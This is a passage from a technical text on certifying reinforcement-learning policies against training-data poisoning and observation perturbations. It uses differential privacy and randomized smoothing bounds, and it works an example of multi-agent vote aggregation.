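Differential privacy gives a shorter argument for certifying the return, which Liu and colleagues do not use. A policy's worst return under observation perturbations depends only on the policy, so the privacy inequality applies to it too. Suppose the 50 noisy policies, each also smoothed at deployment, win 90% of their games on average without an attack. If the perturbation budget is half the smoothing noise σ, the bound of Kumar and colleagues guarantees a 78% win rate. The bound applies to the average because its formula is convex in the win rate. With λ = 0.3 and a negligible δ, poisoning can lower the guarantee to 58%. This guarantee covers both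 attackers together, but it is an average over training runs and holds only if the 90% was measured over episodes in a trusted environment.

Without such an environment, the certificate must also bound how far the attacker can shift the estimate of the clean return. Evaluating the policy on a separate, vetted dataset would remove this problem, but that dataset would need to cover the smoothed policy's actions sufficiently.

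For a team, one corrupted trajectory contains false records for every agent but affects only one part of the data. K therefore counts once for the whole team, whereas an observation attacker's budget grows with the number of victims. Voting separately for each agent can produce a joint action that no subteam chose. Suppose two robots must use different doors, and four subteams assign them doors A and B, A and C, B and A, and C and A. Door A wins both votes, so the robots collide. Voting on joint actions avoids this, but here each joint action gets one vote, so the certificate tolerates no corrupted trajectories.
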